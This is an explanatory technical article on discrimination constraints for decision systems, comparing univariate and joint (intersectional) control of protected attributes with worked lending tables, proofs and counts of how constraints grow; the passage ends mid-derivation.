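# Constraining discrimination on several protected attributes separately or jointly

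## What a discrimination constraint limits

A discrimination constraint is a numerical limit on how much a decision system's outcomes may differ between groups of people. The system may be a bank's lending rule, a program that screens job applicants or a model that scores defendants for a court. The groups are defined by protected attributes, which are characteristics such as gender or race on which a law or policy restricts discrimination. With one protected attribute, the constraint compares the groups within that attribute, such as men and women. With two or more, it can compare the groups within each attribute separately, such as men with women and Black applicants with white applicants, or it can compare every combination jointly, such as Black women, white women, Black men and white men.

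Designers of such systems usually take the list of protected attributes from legislation. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) lists the attributes covered by the European Council's directives as race and ethnic origin, disability, age, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender and nationality. Lawyers distinguish between direct and indirect discrimination on these grounds. In direct discrimination, which US law calls disparate treatment, a person is treated worse because of the attribute itself, as when a landlord turns away a tenant because of race. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. Žliobaitė's example is a club that accepts only a driver's licence as identification, which excludes people with impaired sight.

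The constraints discussed here address indirect discrimination, because they concern a system's outcomes and ignore how it reached them. Deleting race from a model's inputs would not satisfy them. *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard illustration, the US practice of redlining, in which banks refused mortgages based on postal district, which stood in for race.

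### Selection rates and error rates

The simplest decisions have two possible outcomes, such as approving or refusing a loan. Žliobaitė points out that such a decision can discriminate only if one outcome is better for the person concerned. The table below describes an invented lender with 1,000 applicants, on the assumption that someone knows which of them would fail to repay.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Selection rate | Would not repay | Approved among these | False positive rate |
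|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 300 | 180 | 60% | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| White women | 300 | 150 | 50% | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Black men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Black women | 200 | 70 | 35% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| All men | 500 | 280 | 56% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All women | 500 | 220 | 44% | 100 | 16 | 16% |
| All white applicants | 600 | 330 | 55% | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| All Black applicants | 400 | 170 | 42.5% | 80 | 16 | 20% |
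| Everyone | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 200 | 46 | 23% |

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome. Statistical parity, which many papers call demographic parity, holds when all the groups compared have the same selection rate. The lender violates it for gender (56% against 44%) and for race (55% against 42.5%).

False positive rate parity requires groups to have equal false positive rates. A false positive is a person who receives the positive outcome although their true label is negative, here an applicant who gets a loan and would not repay it. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative true label who receive the positive outcome. The same decisions can satisfy one of the two criteria and violate the other. In the table, White men and Black men have equal false positive rates, 30%, but unequal selection rates, 60% and 50%.

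In lending, a false positive still gets the applicant a loan. In a model that predicts reoffending, the positive label is the harmful one, so a high false positive rate means that many people who would not reoffend are predicted to. Measuring statistical parity requires only the decisions and the protected attributes, but measuring false positive rates also requires the true labels, and a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

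The term "equal opportunity" means different things in different papers. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) uses it for equality of false positive rates, while *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) uses it for equality of true positive rates. In the example, the true positive rate is the approval rate among people who would repay.

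Both criteria apply to groups and guarantee nothing to a particular applicant. Individual fairness, a separate family of definitions, requires similar people to receive similar treatment. Žliobaitė illustrates it with twins who differ only in gender and should therefore get identical predictions. Kearns and colleagues find such a guarantee attractive but note that it seems to need more assumptions about the setting, whereas anyone with the data can compute a group rate.

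Exact equality is unrealistic in practice, so constraints allow a tolerance. The best-known is the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, under which agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). If the lender were an employer, it would fail this test on both gender (44/56 ≈ 0.79) and race (42.5/55 ≈ 0.77).

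The rule's legal standing is now weak. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in a June 9, 2026 opinion that the guidelines containing it are unlawful, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its regulations. The National Law Review reported in July that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to take final action in November to rescind its part of the guidelines, effective January 2027. By October, the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Researchers still use the 80% figure as a benchmark, and it influenced the distance measure below.

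### Two forms of the constraint

Calmon and colleagues wrote the constraint for altering a dataset before anyone trains a model on it, but its general form applies equally to a finished system's decisions. Let $D$ stand for one or more protected attributes, and let $\hat{Y}$ be the outcome, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The constraint controls $p(y \mid d)$, the probability of outcome $y$ for people whose protected attributes have the value $d$. If that probability is the same for every $d$, the outcome does not depend on $D$. The constraint limits how far the probability may depart from that state.

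A *reference constraint* compares each group with a target distribution $p_T$:

$$J\big(p(y \mid d),\; p_T(y)\big) \le \epsilon_{y,d} \quad \text{for every group } d \text{ and both outcomes } y.$$

A *pairwise constraint* compares groups with each other:

$$J\big(p(y \mid d_1),\; p(y \mid d_2)\big) \le \epsilon_{y,d_1,d_2} \quad \text{for all } d_1, d_2 \text{ and both outcomes } y.$$

Here $J$ is a measure of distance and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. The subscripts on $\epsilon$ permit a different tolerance for each group and outcome, though a single value is simpler. For the distance the paper uses

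$$J(p, q) = \left| \frac{p}{q} - 1 \right|,$$

which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and 0.2 when one is 20% above or below the other.

We start with the reference form, using the lender's overall approval rate of 50% as the target. For Black women the distance is |0.35/0.50 − 1| = 0.30, which a tolerance of 0.2 would rule out. For white men it is |0.60/0.50 − 1| = 0.20, exactly at the limit.

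Comparing the approval rates of Black women and white men directly gives a distance of |0.35/0.60 − 1|, about 0.42. The pairwise form also covers the reverse order, and because the measure is not symmetric, putting white men's rate in the numerator gives a different distance, |0.60/0.35 − 1|, or about 0.71. The constraint applies to refusals too, for which the same two orders give about 0.63 and 0.38. A single tolerance for this pair would have to be at least 0.71 for the lender to comply.

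Because of that asymmetry, setting $\epsilon$ to 0.2 does not reproduce the four-fifths rule. When applied in both orders, the constraint requires the ratio of two selection rates to lie between 1/1.2, or about 0.83, and 1.2, so a ratio of 0.81 would satisfy the rule and break the constraint. The constraint also restricts refusal rates, which the rule does not cover.

Calmon, Wei and colleagues warn in *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, the conference version of the same paper, that the distance may be needlessly restrictive when $q$ is low. Suppose a lender approves 2% of one group and 3% of another. The approval rates differ by one percentage point, and the distance is 0.5. The refusal rates, 98% and 97%, also differ by one point, but the distance between them is about 0.01.

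The reference form needs a target, which is hard to choose. The overall rate in past data is easy to use but, as Calmon and colleagues acknowledge, may perpetuate any bias in those data. They consider the choice of a fairer target largely open. The pairwise form needs no target but requires more constraints, whose number grows with the square of the number of groups. It also doesn't restrict the overall rate, so a lender that approves 1% of every group satisfies it perfectly. Calmon and colleagues advise setting the tolerance by a legal definition where a clear one exists, and otherwise by consulting domain experts and the people affected.

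A theorem in the same paper relates $\epsilon$ to how accurately an observer who sees only the outcome can guess a person's group. If the observer is more than $1 + \epsilon$ times as likely to be right as someone who always names the largest group, then at least one group must lie more than $\epsilon$ away from the target, whatever the target is. In the table, guessing "man" for every approved applicant and "woman" for every refused one is right 560 times in 1,000, whereas always guessing the same gender is right 500 times. The ratio is 1.12, so no target could bring both genders within a tolerance of less than 0.12.

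Both forms describe the population as a whole, but we can apply them within segments by conditioning on further variables. The usual example is university admissions. A gap between men and women across the whole university can shrink or reverse within departments if women apply more often to the departments that reject most applicants. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Conditioning guards against it, but each segment must hold enough people for a valid comparison.

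### Joint and univariate control

The formulas do not fix what $d$ is when there are several protected attributes. Calmon and colleagues let $d$ range over all combinations of the attributes' values, so with gender and race the constraint applies to each of the four groups at the top of the table. They call this *joint* discrimination control. The alternative, *univariate* control, imposes a constraint of the same form for each attribute separately, "gender without regard to race and vice-versa".

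With the reference form, a 50% target and a tolerance of 0.2, the lender gets a different verdict from each:

| Control | Groups and their distances from the target | Largest distance | Within 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Univariate, gender | Men 0.12, women 0.12 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Univariate, race | White 0.10, Black 0.15 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Joint | White men 0.20, white women 0, Black men 0, Black women 0.30 | 0.30 | No |

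The approval rate for all women is a weighted average of the rates for white women and Black women, so it lies between those two rates. A system that meets the joint constraint therefore also meets the univariate ones at the same target and tolerance. The table shows that a system can meet the univariate constraints without meeting the joint one.

Calmon and colleagues chose joint control because it is more stringent, and added that legal formulations tend to be univariate. They offer no further argument for the choice. Joint control was little burden in their experiments, which had two protected attributes with two values each. In one dataset, they got down to two races by dropping those with few records. Their remark about the law fits the four-fifths rule, which lists attributes singly ("any race, sex, or ethnic group").

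### Names in the research literature

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989 for discrimination that no single attribute can account for, as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recounts. Machine learning researchers use the term more narrowly, for measurable differences between groups defined by several attributes at once. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that this captures only part of the original idea.

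Univariate constraints have several names. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) use "marginal" fairness in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, as do Molina and Loiseau (2022) in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*. The term comes from statistics, where summing a joint distribution over the other variables gives a marginal distribution. Yang and colleagues prefer "independent group fairness", meaning only that each attribute is checked separately. This differs from statistical independence, which Molina and Loiseau also discuss, and under which a person's gender would carry no information about their race.

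The meaning of "intersectional" varies more. Some papers use it only for groups that fix a value on every attribute, such as Black women when the attributes are race and gender. Others also include groups that fix only some of the attributes, such as women as a whole. Kearns and colleagues go further with "subgroup fairness," which starts from a family of yes-or-no rules over the protected attributes and protects the group each rule picks out.

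| Name in the literature | Used by | Groups under comparison | Equivalent term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal fairness | Němeček and colleagues; Molina and Loiseau | Values of one attribute at a time | Univariate constraint |
| Independent group fairness | Yang and colleagues | Values of each attribute, separately | Univariate constraints on all attributes |
| Single fairness | *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* | Values of one attribute | Univariate constraint |
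| Intersectional fairness, narrow sense | Yang and colleagues; Molina and Loiseau | Every full combination of values | Joint constraint |
| Intersectional fairness, wide sense | Němeček and colleagues | Combinations over any subset of the attributes | Joint and univariate constraints together, plus those in between |
| Subgroup fairness | Kearns and colleagues | Every group that a chosen family of rules picks out | Constraint over a subgroup class |

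Yang and colleagues call the groups in the wide sense "gerrymandering" groups. Older work, including Žliobaitė's survey, uses the term "multiple discrimination" for discrimination against a person on more than one ground.

The strength of a guarantee can depend on whether it uses the narrow or the wide sense. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) requires a definition to protect every combination, such as Black women, and also single values, such as women. With the ratio distance above, protection for single values follows from protection for combinations, by the averaging argument. It may not follow with a measure that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population, because gaps within the limit for Black women and for white women can add up to a gap for women that exceeds it.

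## Why equal treatment on each attribute can hide unequal combinations

A system can accept men and women at the same rate, and Black and white people at the same rate, yet accept everyone in some combinations of race and gender and nobody in others. In an example from Kearns and colleagues, Black men, Black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter of the population. The classifier accepts all Black men and all white women and rejects everyone else, so it accepts half of each race and half of each gender.

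| Selection rate | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White people | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The selection rate is 50% for each gender and each race, so the classifier meets exact univariate constraints on both attributes. But the selection rates of Black men and Black women differ by 100 percentage points.

The same is true of error rates. Suppose half the members of each combination have a positive true label. The false positive rate is then 50% for each gender and each race, but 100% for Black men and white women and zero for everyone else. Kearns and colleagues call this pattern "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, and they use the term whether or not anyone intended the result.

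### Gaps that cancel

Equal rates on each attribute can hide unequal combinations because a group's rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates. For example, 60% of the invented lender's female applicants are white and 40% are Black, with approval rates of 50% and 35%, so the rate for all women is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 35% = 44%. For false positive rates, the weights are each subgroup's share of the women whose true label is negative.

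An average can hide differences between the groups it combines. In Kearns and colleagues' example, men are 100 percentage points ahead of women among Black people and 100 points behind among white people. The two gaps have opposite signs and equal weights, so the overall gap between men and women is zero.

Molina and Loiseau give an example with rates less extreme than 0% and 100%, in which two of the combinations have an acceptance rate of 75% and the other two 25%. Each gender and each race still has a rate of exactly 50%, although people in the favoured combinations are three times as likely to be accepted.

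With many attributes, gaps between combinations can cancel out in the single-attribute rates even when the gaps follow no pattern. Molina and Loiseau generated random distributions over ten two-valued attributes and found almost no unfairness when they measured each attribute separately. Each single-attribute rate averages the rates of 512 combinations. If every combination's rate is a random number between 0% and 100% and the combinations are equally common, that average has a standard deviation of only about 1.3 percentage points. All twenty single-attribute rates would then be close to 50%, while the rates for combinations would range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

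Maximising accuracy under univariate constraints can also produce a cancelling pattern. Yang and colleagues construct a case with three independent attributes, each present in half the population. People with more of the attributes are more likely to have a positive true label. The table compares an optimal classifier under exact univariate parity with one under exact joint parity.

| Attributes a person has | Share of population | Positive true label | Accepted, univariate parity | Accepted, joint parity |
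|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/8 | 86.4% | 46.4% | 38.4% |
| Two | 3/8 | 57.6% | 57.6% | 38.4% |
| One | 3/8 | 38.4% | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| None | 1/8 | 25.6% | 65.6% | 38.4% |

An unconstrained classifier that matched the true labels would accept 60% of the people who have a given attribute and 40% of those who lack it. The univariate solution closes this gap for all three attributes by changing only the first and last rows. People with all three attributes count towards all three of the higher acceptance rates, so accepting fewer of them lowers all three. Accepting more people with none of the attributes likewise raises the three lower rates.

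These two changes are the most efficient way to reach 50% everywhere, and they reverse the order of the two groups at the ends. People with none of the attributes, who are the least likely to have a positive label, now have the highest acceptance rate. The lowest rate is 59% of the highest, so the combinations would fail a four-fifths test that each attribute passes perfectly.

Yang and colleagues measure error as the average distance between a combination's acceptance rate and its share of positive labels. This error is 0.1 for the univariate solution and 0.148 for the joint one. Minimising error under only the univariate constraints therefore favours the cancelling pattern over equal rates.

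### How much univariate parity leaves free

We can count what exact univariate parity fails to fix. Let one attribute have $K_1$ values and another $K_2$, and suppose that every combination has at least one member. There are then $K_1K_2$ combination rates. Parity on the first attribute imposes $K_1 - 1$ equations and parity on the second imposes $K_2 - 1$. One further number, the overall selection rate, is free but affects everyone alike. That leaves

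$$K_1K_2 - (K_1 - 1) - (K_2 - 1) - 1 = (K_1 - 1)(K_2 - 1)$$

independent contrasts between combinations that the constraints do not touch. Statisticians call these interactions. An example is the difference between the gender gap among Black applicants and the gender gap among white applicants. Two genders and two races leave one free contrast, two genders and five races leave four, and five races and six age bands leave 20. The only remaining limit on them is that no rate can fall below 0% or exceed 100%.

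The lender's 1,000 applicants illustrate the single contrast for two genders and two races. Suppose the lender first approves 50% of each combination. It then approves n more Black men and n more white women, but n fewer Black women and n fewer white men. The total approvals for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants all stay the same.

| Approvals shifted in each combination | White men (300) | White women (300) | Black men (200) | Black women (200) | Each gender and each race |
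|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 33% | 67% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 100 | 17% | 83% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The number of approvals shifted is the same in all four columns, but it changes the approval rates of smaller groups more. With 100 approvals shifted, the lender rejects every Black woman while still approving 17% of white men. A lender could reject everyone in a very small combination and offset this by changing the rates of larger combinations by a percentage point or two.

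### Gaps that accumulate

Univariate constraints can also miss a large disparity when nothing cancels. Take gender and race as independent and equally common again, with these selection rates:

| Selection rate | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Black people | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Both races | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.405 |

Women's rate is 0.36/0.45 = 0.80 of men's, and Black people's rate is 0.80 of white people's, so the system barely passes the four-fifths rule on both attributes. But Black women's rate is 0.32/0.50 = 0.64 of white men's, well below the threshold.

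In this table, being a woman multiplies the selection rate by 0.8, and so does being Black. Each univariate test measures only one of these factors, but Black women face both. If further independent attributes each had the same effect, every attribute would still pass its own test with a ratio of 0.80, but the ratio between the lowest and highest selection rates across combinations would fall to 0.51 with three attributes and 0.41 with four.

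A univariate report shows part of the disparity on each attribute when gaps accumulate, and a reader can recover the rest by multiplying the ratios. If the gaps cancel instead, the report shows no disparity on any attribute, so multiplying the ratios doesn't reveal the disparity between combinations.

### Why a joint limit also limits each attribute

The implication does hold in the other direction, and the averaging argument that establishes it for reference constraints also works for gaps and ratios between groups. Let $r_s$ be the selection rate of combination $s$, and let $R_g$ be the rate of a larger group $g$ made up of whole combinations, such as all women. Then

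$$R_g = \sum_{s \in g} w_s r_s, \qquad w_s \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{s \in g} w_s = 1.$$

An average cannot be smaller than its smallest part or larger than its largest, so

$$\min_s r_s \;\le\; R_g \;\le\; \max_s r_s.$$

This is true of every group $g$. The highest single-attribute rate is therefore no higher than the highest combination rate, and the lowest is no lower than the lowest combination rate. It follows that

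$$\max_g R_g - \min_g R_g \;\le\; \max_s r_s - \min_s r_s \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\min_g R_g}{\max_g R_g} \;\ge\; \frac{\min_s r_s}{\max_s r_s}.$$

If the rates for any two combinations of gender and race differ by at most five points, then so do the rates for any two genders and any two races. If every combination's rate is at least 80% of the highest combination's rate, then every gender's rate is at least 80% of the highest gender's rate, and the same holds for races.

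The result also means that if an auditor finds a gap on one attribute, some pair of combinations must have a gap at least as large. From the lender's ratio of 0.79 between women and men, the auditor can conclude, without any data on combinations, that some combination's approval rate is at most 0.79 times another's. But passing a univariate test does not rule out gaps between combinations, as the cancelling example shows.

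*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* proves a version of this result for its own measure, differential fairness. A system is $\epsilon$-differentially fair if, for every outcome, the ratio of the probabilities for any two combinations lies between $e^{-\epsilon}$ and $e^{\epsilon}$. Theorem VIII.1 shows that a system that is $\epsilon$-differentially fair for gender, race and nationality together is also $\epsilon$-differentially fair for any smaller set of them, such as gender alone or gender and nationality. The proof bounds the largest and smallest probabilities by averaging, as above.

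The same paper tests the theorem on a case of Simpson's paradox, with invented university admissions adapted from data on kidney stone treatments:

| Admitted | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 88.2% |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 72.0% |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | 80.3% |

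Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race but the lower rate overall, because most of its applicants belong to race 2, where rates are lower. A figure for one attribute alone can thus misstate which group is favored, although its size stays within the joint limit. The smallest $\epsilon$ that the admissions satisfy is 0.23 for gender, 0.87 for race and 1.51 for the combinations. The last figure comes from the refusal rates, which are 31% for gender B applicants of race 2 and 7% for gender A applicants of race 1, a ratio of about 4.5.

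The most general statement is Proposition 3.2 of Yang and colleagues. If every combination satisfies a limit on a quasi-convex measure of unfairness, then so does every group defined only by the protected attributes. This covers women, Black people and less usual groups, such as everyone who is either a woman or Black. A measure is quasi-convex if its value for a mixture never exceeds the largest of its values for the parts. (The appendix says "quasiconcave", but the proof uses the inequality for quasi-convexity.) The result holds because Yang and colleagues describe each group by its confusion matrix, a table of how often members with each true label receive each prediction, and a larger group's matrix is a weighted average of the matrices of its combinations.

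Later work treats the one-way implication as settled. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) derives it from the law of total probability, which is another name for the averaging formula. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, cite the implication as a reason to focus on joint constraints. They merge all the attributes into a single attribute with one value for each combination.

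The proof has two requirements that are easy to break in practice. First, the constraint must cover every combination. Suppose a designer skips a small combination that makes up a fifth of all women, and the system approves none of its members and 50% of everyone else. The covered combinations then have equal approval rates, but the overall rate is 40% for women and 50% for men. Second, the measure must not weight gaps by group size. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) gives a two-attribute example in which a size-weighted measure weakens the implication and leaves a disparity of 0.4 on one attribute.

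### When separate figures predict the joint one

The accumulating example suggests multiplying the ratios for the separate attributes as a shortcut. Molina and Loiseau worked out when this is exact. They measure the disparity between two groups by the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio of their outcome rates. Equal rates give 0, a ratio of 0.8 gives 0.22, and the order of the groups makes no difference. Logarithms turn products into sums, so multiplying ratios becomes adding disparities. Their measure of joint unfairness, $u^*$, is the largest disparity between any two combinations of attribute values on any outcome, which equals the smallest $\epsilon$ for which differential fairness holds.

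Their Proposition 3.1 requires two conditions:

1. The protected attributes are statistically independent in the population.
2. The attributes are also independent among the people who receive each outcome, so that gender carries no information about race among approved applicants, nor among refused ones.

Under these conditions,

$$u^* = \max_y \sum_k u_k(y) \;\le\; \sum_k u_k^*,$$

where $u_k(y)$ is the largest disparity on outcome $y$ between two values of attribute $k$, and $u_k^*$ is that attribute's largest disparity on any outcome.

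The proof starts from Bayes' rule, which expresses the probability of outcome $y$ for combination $a$ as $P(a \mid y)P(y)/P(a)$. The second condition splits $P(a \mid y)$ into one factor for each attribute, and the first does the same for $P(a)$. Rearranging the factors gives

$$P(y \mid a) = P(y) \prod_k \frac{P(y \mid a_k)}{P(y)}.$$

Each attribute thus multiplies the overall rate by a factor that does not depend on the other attributes. The most favoured combination has the best value on every attribute and the least favoured has the worst, so the ratio of their rates is the product of the univariate ratios.

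The first condition alone is not enough. In the cancelling example, race and gender are independent in the population, but the classifier ties them together by accepting only Black men and white women. The formula would predict no disparity, although the actual disparity is as large as possible.

### Can both conditions hold?

Molina and Loiseau call their conditions too strong to expect in practice. For a decision with only two outcomes, a short calculation gives a sharper result. Let $p$ be the approval rate. For each value $a$ of the first attribute, let $\Delta_1(a)$ be its share among approved people minus its share among refused people, and define $\Delta_2(b)$ in the same way for the second attribute. If the second condition holds, then

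$$P(a, b) - P(a)P(b) = p(1-p)\,\Delta_1(a)\,\Delta_2(b).$$

The first condition makes the left side zero for every pair of values. Since $p$ is neither 0 nor 1, either $\Delta_1$ is zero for every $a$ or $\Delta_2$ is zero for every $b$. So one of the two attributes has no association with the outcome. With more attributes, the same holds for every pair, so at most one attribute can have a univariate gap.

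In *Dependence and Relevance*, Geiger and Heckerman (1993) prove a related theorem about networks of variables. The theorem gives the same conclusion when the attributes are also two-valued and every combination of attributes and outcome has positive probability.

For approve-or-refuse decisions, then, at least one of the two conditions fails whenever two or more attributes have nonzero gaps, which is the only case where someone would need to add them.

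More than two outcomes remove the obstacle. Geiger and Heckerman's own example has two independent coin tosses and a third variable, with four values, that records both results. The tosses are independent overall and also once the third variable is known, although that variable depends on both. Three outcomes are enough, as Jiang, Ding and Geng (2014), in *Qualitative evaluation of associations by the transitivity of the association signs*, show with a table of counts that they take from Birch (1963). Here it is with the variables renamed as a loan decision:

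| Applicants | Loan at standard rate | Loan at higher rate | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men (7) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Black men (7) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| White women (7) | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Black women (7) | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Both conditions hold exactly here, and both gender and race are associated with the outcome. Men get standard loans twice as often as women, and white applicants get them twice as often as Black applicants. The product of these two ratios is 4, which is the actual ratio between white men and Black women. For refusals, gender has no effect and Black applicants are refused at four times the rate of white applicants, so the product is again 4.

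The table also shows why the formula adds the disparities separately for each outcome. Gender's worst ratio on any outcome is 2 and race's is 4. Multiplying them gives 8, twice the true figure. If we merge the two kinds of loan into "approved", the outcome has only two values and the gender disparity disappears, as the calculation above requires, because the lender approves nine of 14 men and nine of 14 women.

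A weaker version is more useful for two-outcome decisions. Molina and Loiseau note that if only one outcome matters, the univariate disparities on that outcome add up exactly. The second condition then has to hold only among the people who receive that outcome. The example with rates of 0.50, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.32 meets this requirement for approvals, so 0.80 × 0.80 gives exactly 0.64. The example fails the requirement for refusals, where the product of the univariate ratios is 1.35 and the actual ratio is 1.36.

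In most other cases the sum is an approximation, and its accuracy depends on how nearly the conditions hold. Gender and race are independent among our invented lender's applicants and nearly independent among those it approves. White men make up 36% of the approved, compared with the 37% expected under independence. Multiplying the lender's univariate ratios gives 0.79 × 0.77 ≈ 0.61, close to the actual ratio of 0.58 between Black women and white men. Molina and Loiseau build on the same approximation to estimate joint unfairness when data on some combinations are scarce.

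### A bound for dependent attributes

Real protected attributes are seldom independent, and Molina and Loiseau also derive a bound for that case. It applies to random comparisons, not to the worst pair of combinations. Each comparison involves picking one of the system's decisions at random, picking two people independently from those who received that outcome, and comparing how often people with each of their combinations receive it. In all but a chosen fraction of these comparisons, the disparity is guaranteed to be no larger than the sum of the univariate disparities plus a penalty.

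The penalty is proportional to a measure of how strongly the attributes depend on each other, both in the population and among people with the same outcome. It is zero only if both conditions of Proposition 3.1 hold. It grows as the excluded fraction of comparisons shrinks, and is about three times as large when 1% are excluded instead of 10%.

The bound was loose in experiments on US census data. With 10% of comparisons excluded, it was far above the disparity that the remaining comparisons actually reached, and the tighter variants tested were also loose. One reason is that the proof relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the mean and variance of a quantity and so must hold for even the worst distribution with that mean and variance.

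The invented lender's attributes are almost independent, but with 10% of comparisons excluded, the bound guarantees only that the ratio between two combinations is at least 0.47. The actual ratio for the worst pair is 0.58. The excluded comparisons can also include all those that involve a very small combination, whose rate is the easiest for other combinations to offset. Molina and Loiseau use the bound mainly to explain how univariate and joint unfairness are related, and it is too weak to certify that a system meets a joint constraint.

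## How the number of groups and constraints grows

Figures for separate attributes cannot certify that a system meets a joint constraint, so a designer who wants the joint guarantee has to constrain the combinations themselves. Suppose there are $k$ protected attributes with $K_1, \dots, K_k$ values. The attribute domain, which is the set of all combinations, has size

$$|D| = K_1 \times K_2 \times \dots \times K_k,$$

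while the number of single-attribute groups is only $K_1 + K_2 + \dots + K_k$.

Private US employers with 100 or more employees must count their staff each year by sex and by seven categories of race or ethnicity, according to EEOC's *Overview of the EEO-1 Component 1 Report*. EEOC (2020) lists the options for sex as male and female. These categories make 2 × 7 = 14 intersectional groups, compared with 2 + 7 = 9 single-attribute groups.

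Any $n$ groups form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the 14 intersectional groups form 91. Univariate control compares only 22 pairs, one between the two genders and 21 among the seven racial categories. Adding three age bands adds three pairs to univariate control, but it triples the number of intersectional groups and multiplies the number of joint pairs by more than nine.

| Attributes | Single-attribute groups | Univariate pairs | Intersectional groups | Joint pairs |
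|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 genders, 7 racial categories | 9 | 22 | 14 | 91 |
| The same and 3 age bands | 12 | 25 | 42 | 861 |
| 6 religions, 7 races, 20 countries of origin, 3 sexual orientations | 36 | 229 | 2,520 | 3,173,940 |

The last row comes from *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025), which gives these answer options as typical of a census or social survey.

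### From pairs to written constraints

Calmon and colleagues state that the number of reference constraints grows in proportion to $|D|$ and the number of pairwise constraints in proportion to $|D|^2$. The exact numbers depend on how the constraints are written. Their pairwise form covers each pair in both orders and for both outcomes, so each pair needs four constraints. The reference form needs one constraint for each combination of group and outcome.

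| Constraints for two outcomes | Gender and race | Gender, race and age |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, univariate | 18 | 24 |
| Reference, joint | 28 | 84 |
| Pairwise, univariate | 88 | 100 |
| Pairwise, joint | 364 | 3,444 |

Conditioning on further variables multiplies all of these numbers by the number of segments. The EEO-1 report divides staff into ten job categories, so an employer that wanted pairwise joint control of gender and race within each category would have 3,640 constraints. Criteria based on error rates can multiply the number again, as equalized odds does by requiring one set of constraints for equal true positive rates and another for equal false positive rates.

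### Groups that fix only some attributes

Intersectional fairness in the wide sense also protects groups that fix some attributes and leave others open, such as Black women of any age. With $k$ attributes that have two values each, every attribute can be fixed at either value or left open, which gives $3^k$ groups. Filippi, Zannone and Koshiyama (2023), in *Intersectional Fairness*, reach the same total by adding up the groups with no open attributes, one open attribute and so on. The total includes the whole population, which is the group with every attribute open.

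| Two-valued attributes, $k$ | Single-attribute groups, $2k$ | Intersectional groups, $2^k$ | Groups fixing any subset, $3^k$ | Pairs of intersectional groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 243 | 496 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 523,776 |

With more values per attribute, the wide sense covers $(K_1+1)(K_2+1)\cdots(K_k+1)$ groups, which is 24 for gender and race and 96 when age is added. A subgroup class can be larger still. A class containing every possible union of combinations has $2^{|D|}$ members, counting the empty one, which is 16,384 for gender and race and over four trillion when age is added.

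Most of these groups need no constraint of their own, because a joint limit also covers every larger group made up of whole combinations. With ten two-valued attributes, constraining 1,024 groups protects all 59,049, along with any other union of the 1,024. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* presents this as a mainly practical advantage of its ratio measure. Under a size-weighted measure, the designer would have to constrain each of the 59,049 groups.

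The constraints on single attributes are redundant only if their tolerance is no tighter than the tolerance for combinations. A designer who lets combinations differ by up to 25% but genders and races by only 10% has to keep the constraints on the 22 univariate pairs as well as those on the 91 joint pairs.

Rates for the coarser groups also take little computation. Filippi and colleagues count the people and the favourable outcomes in each combination in one pass through the data, then add up those counts to get the totals for the coarser groups. The work grows roughly as $N + 3^k$ for $N$ people and $k$ attributes, compared with $N \times 3^k$ for a separate pass per group. For a million people and ten attributes, that is about a million steps instead of 59 billion.

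### Replacing the pairs with a highest and a lowest rate

If all pairs share one tolerance, the quadratic count is avoidable. Let $r_d$ be the rate at which group $d$ receives a given outcome. For two groups $a$ and $b$, the constraint $|r_a/r_b - 1| \le \epsilon$ has an upper half and a lower half:

$$r_a \le (1+\epsilon)\,r_b \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_a \ge (1-\epsilon)\,r_b.$$

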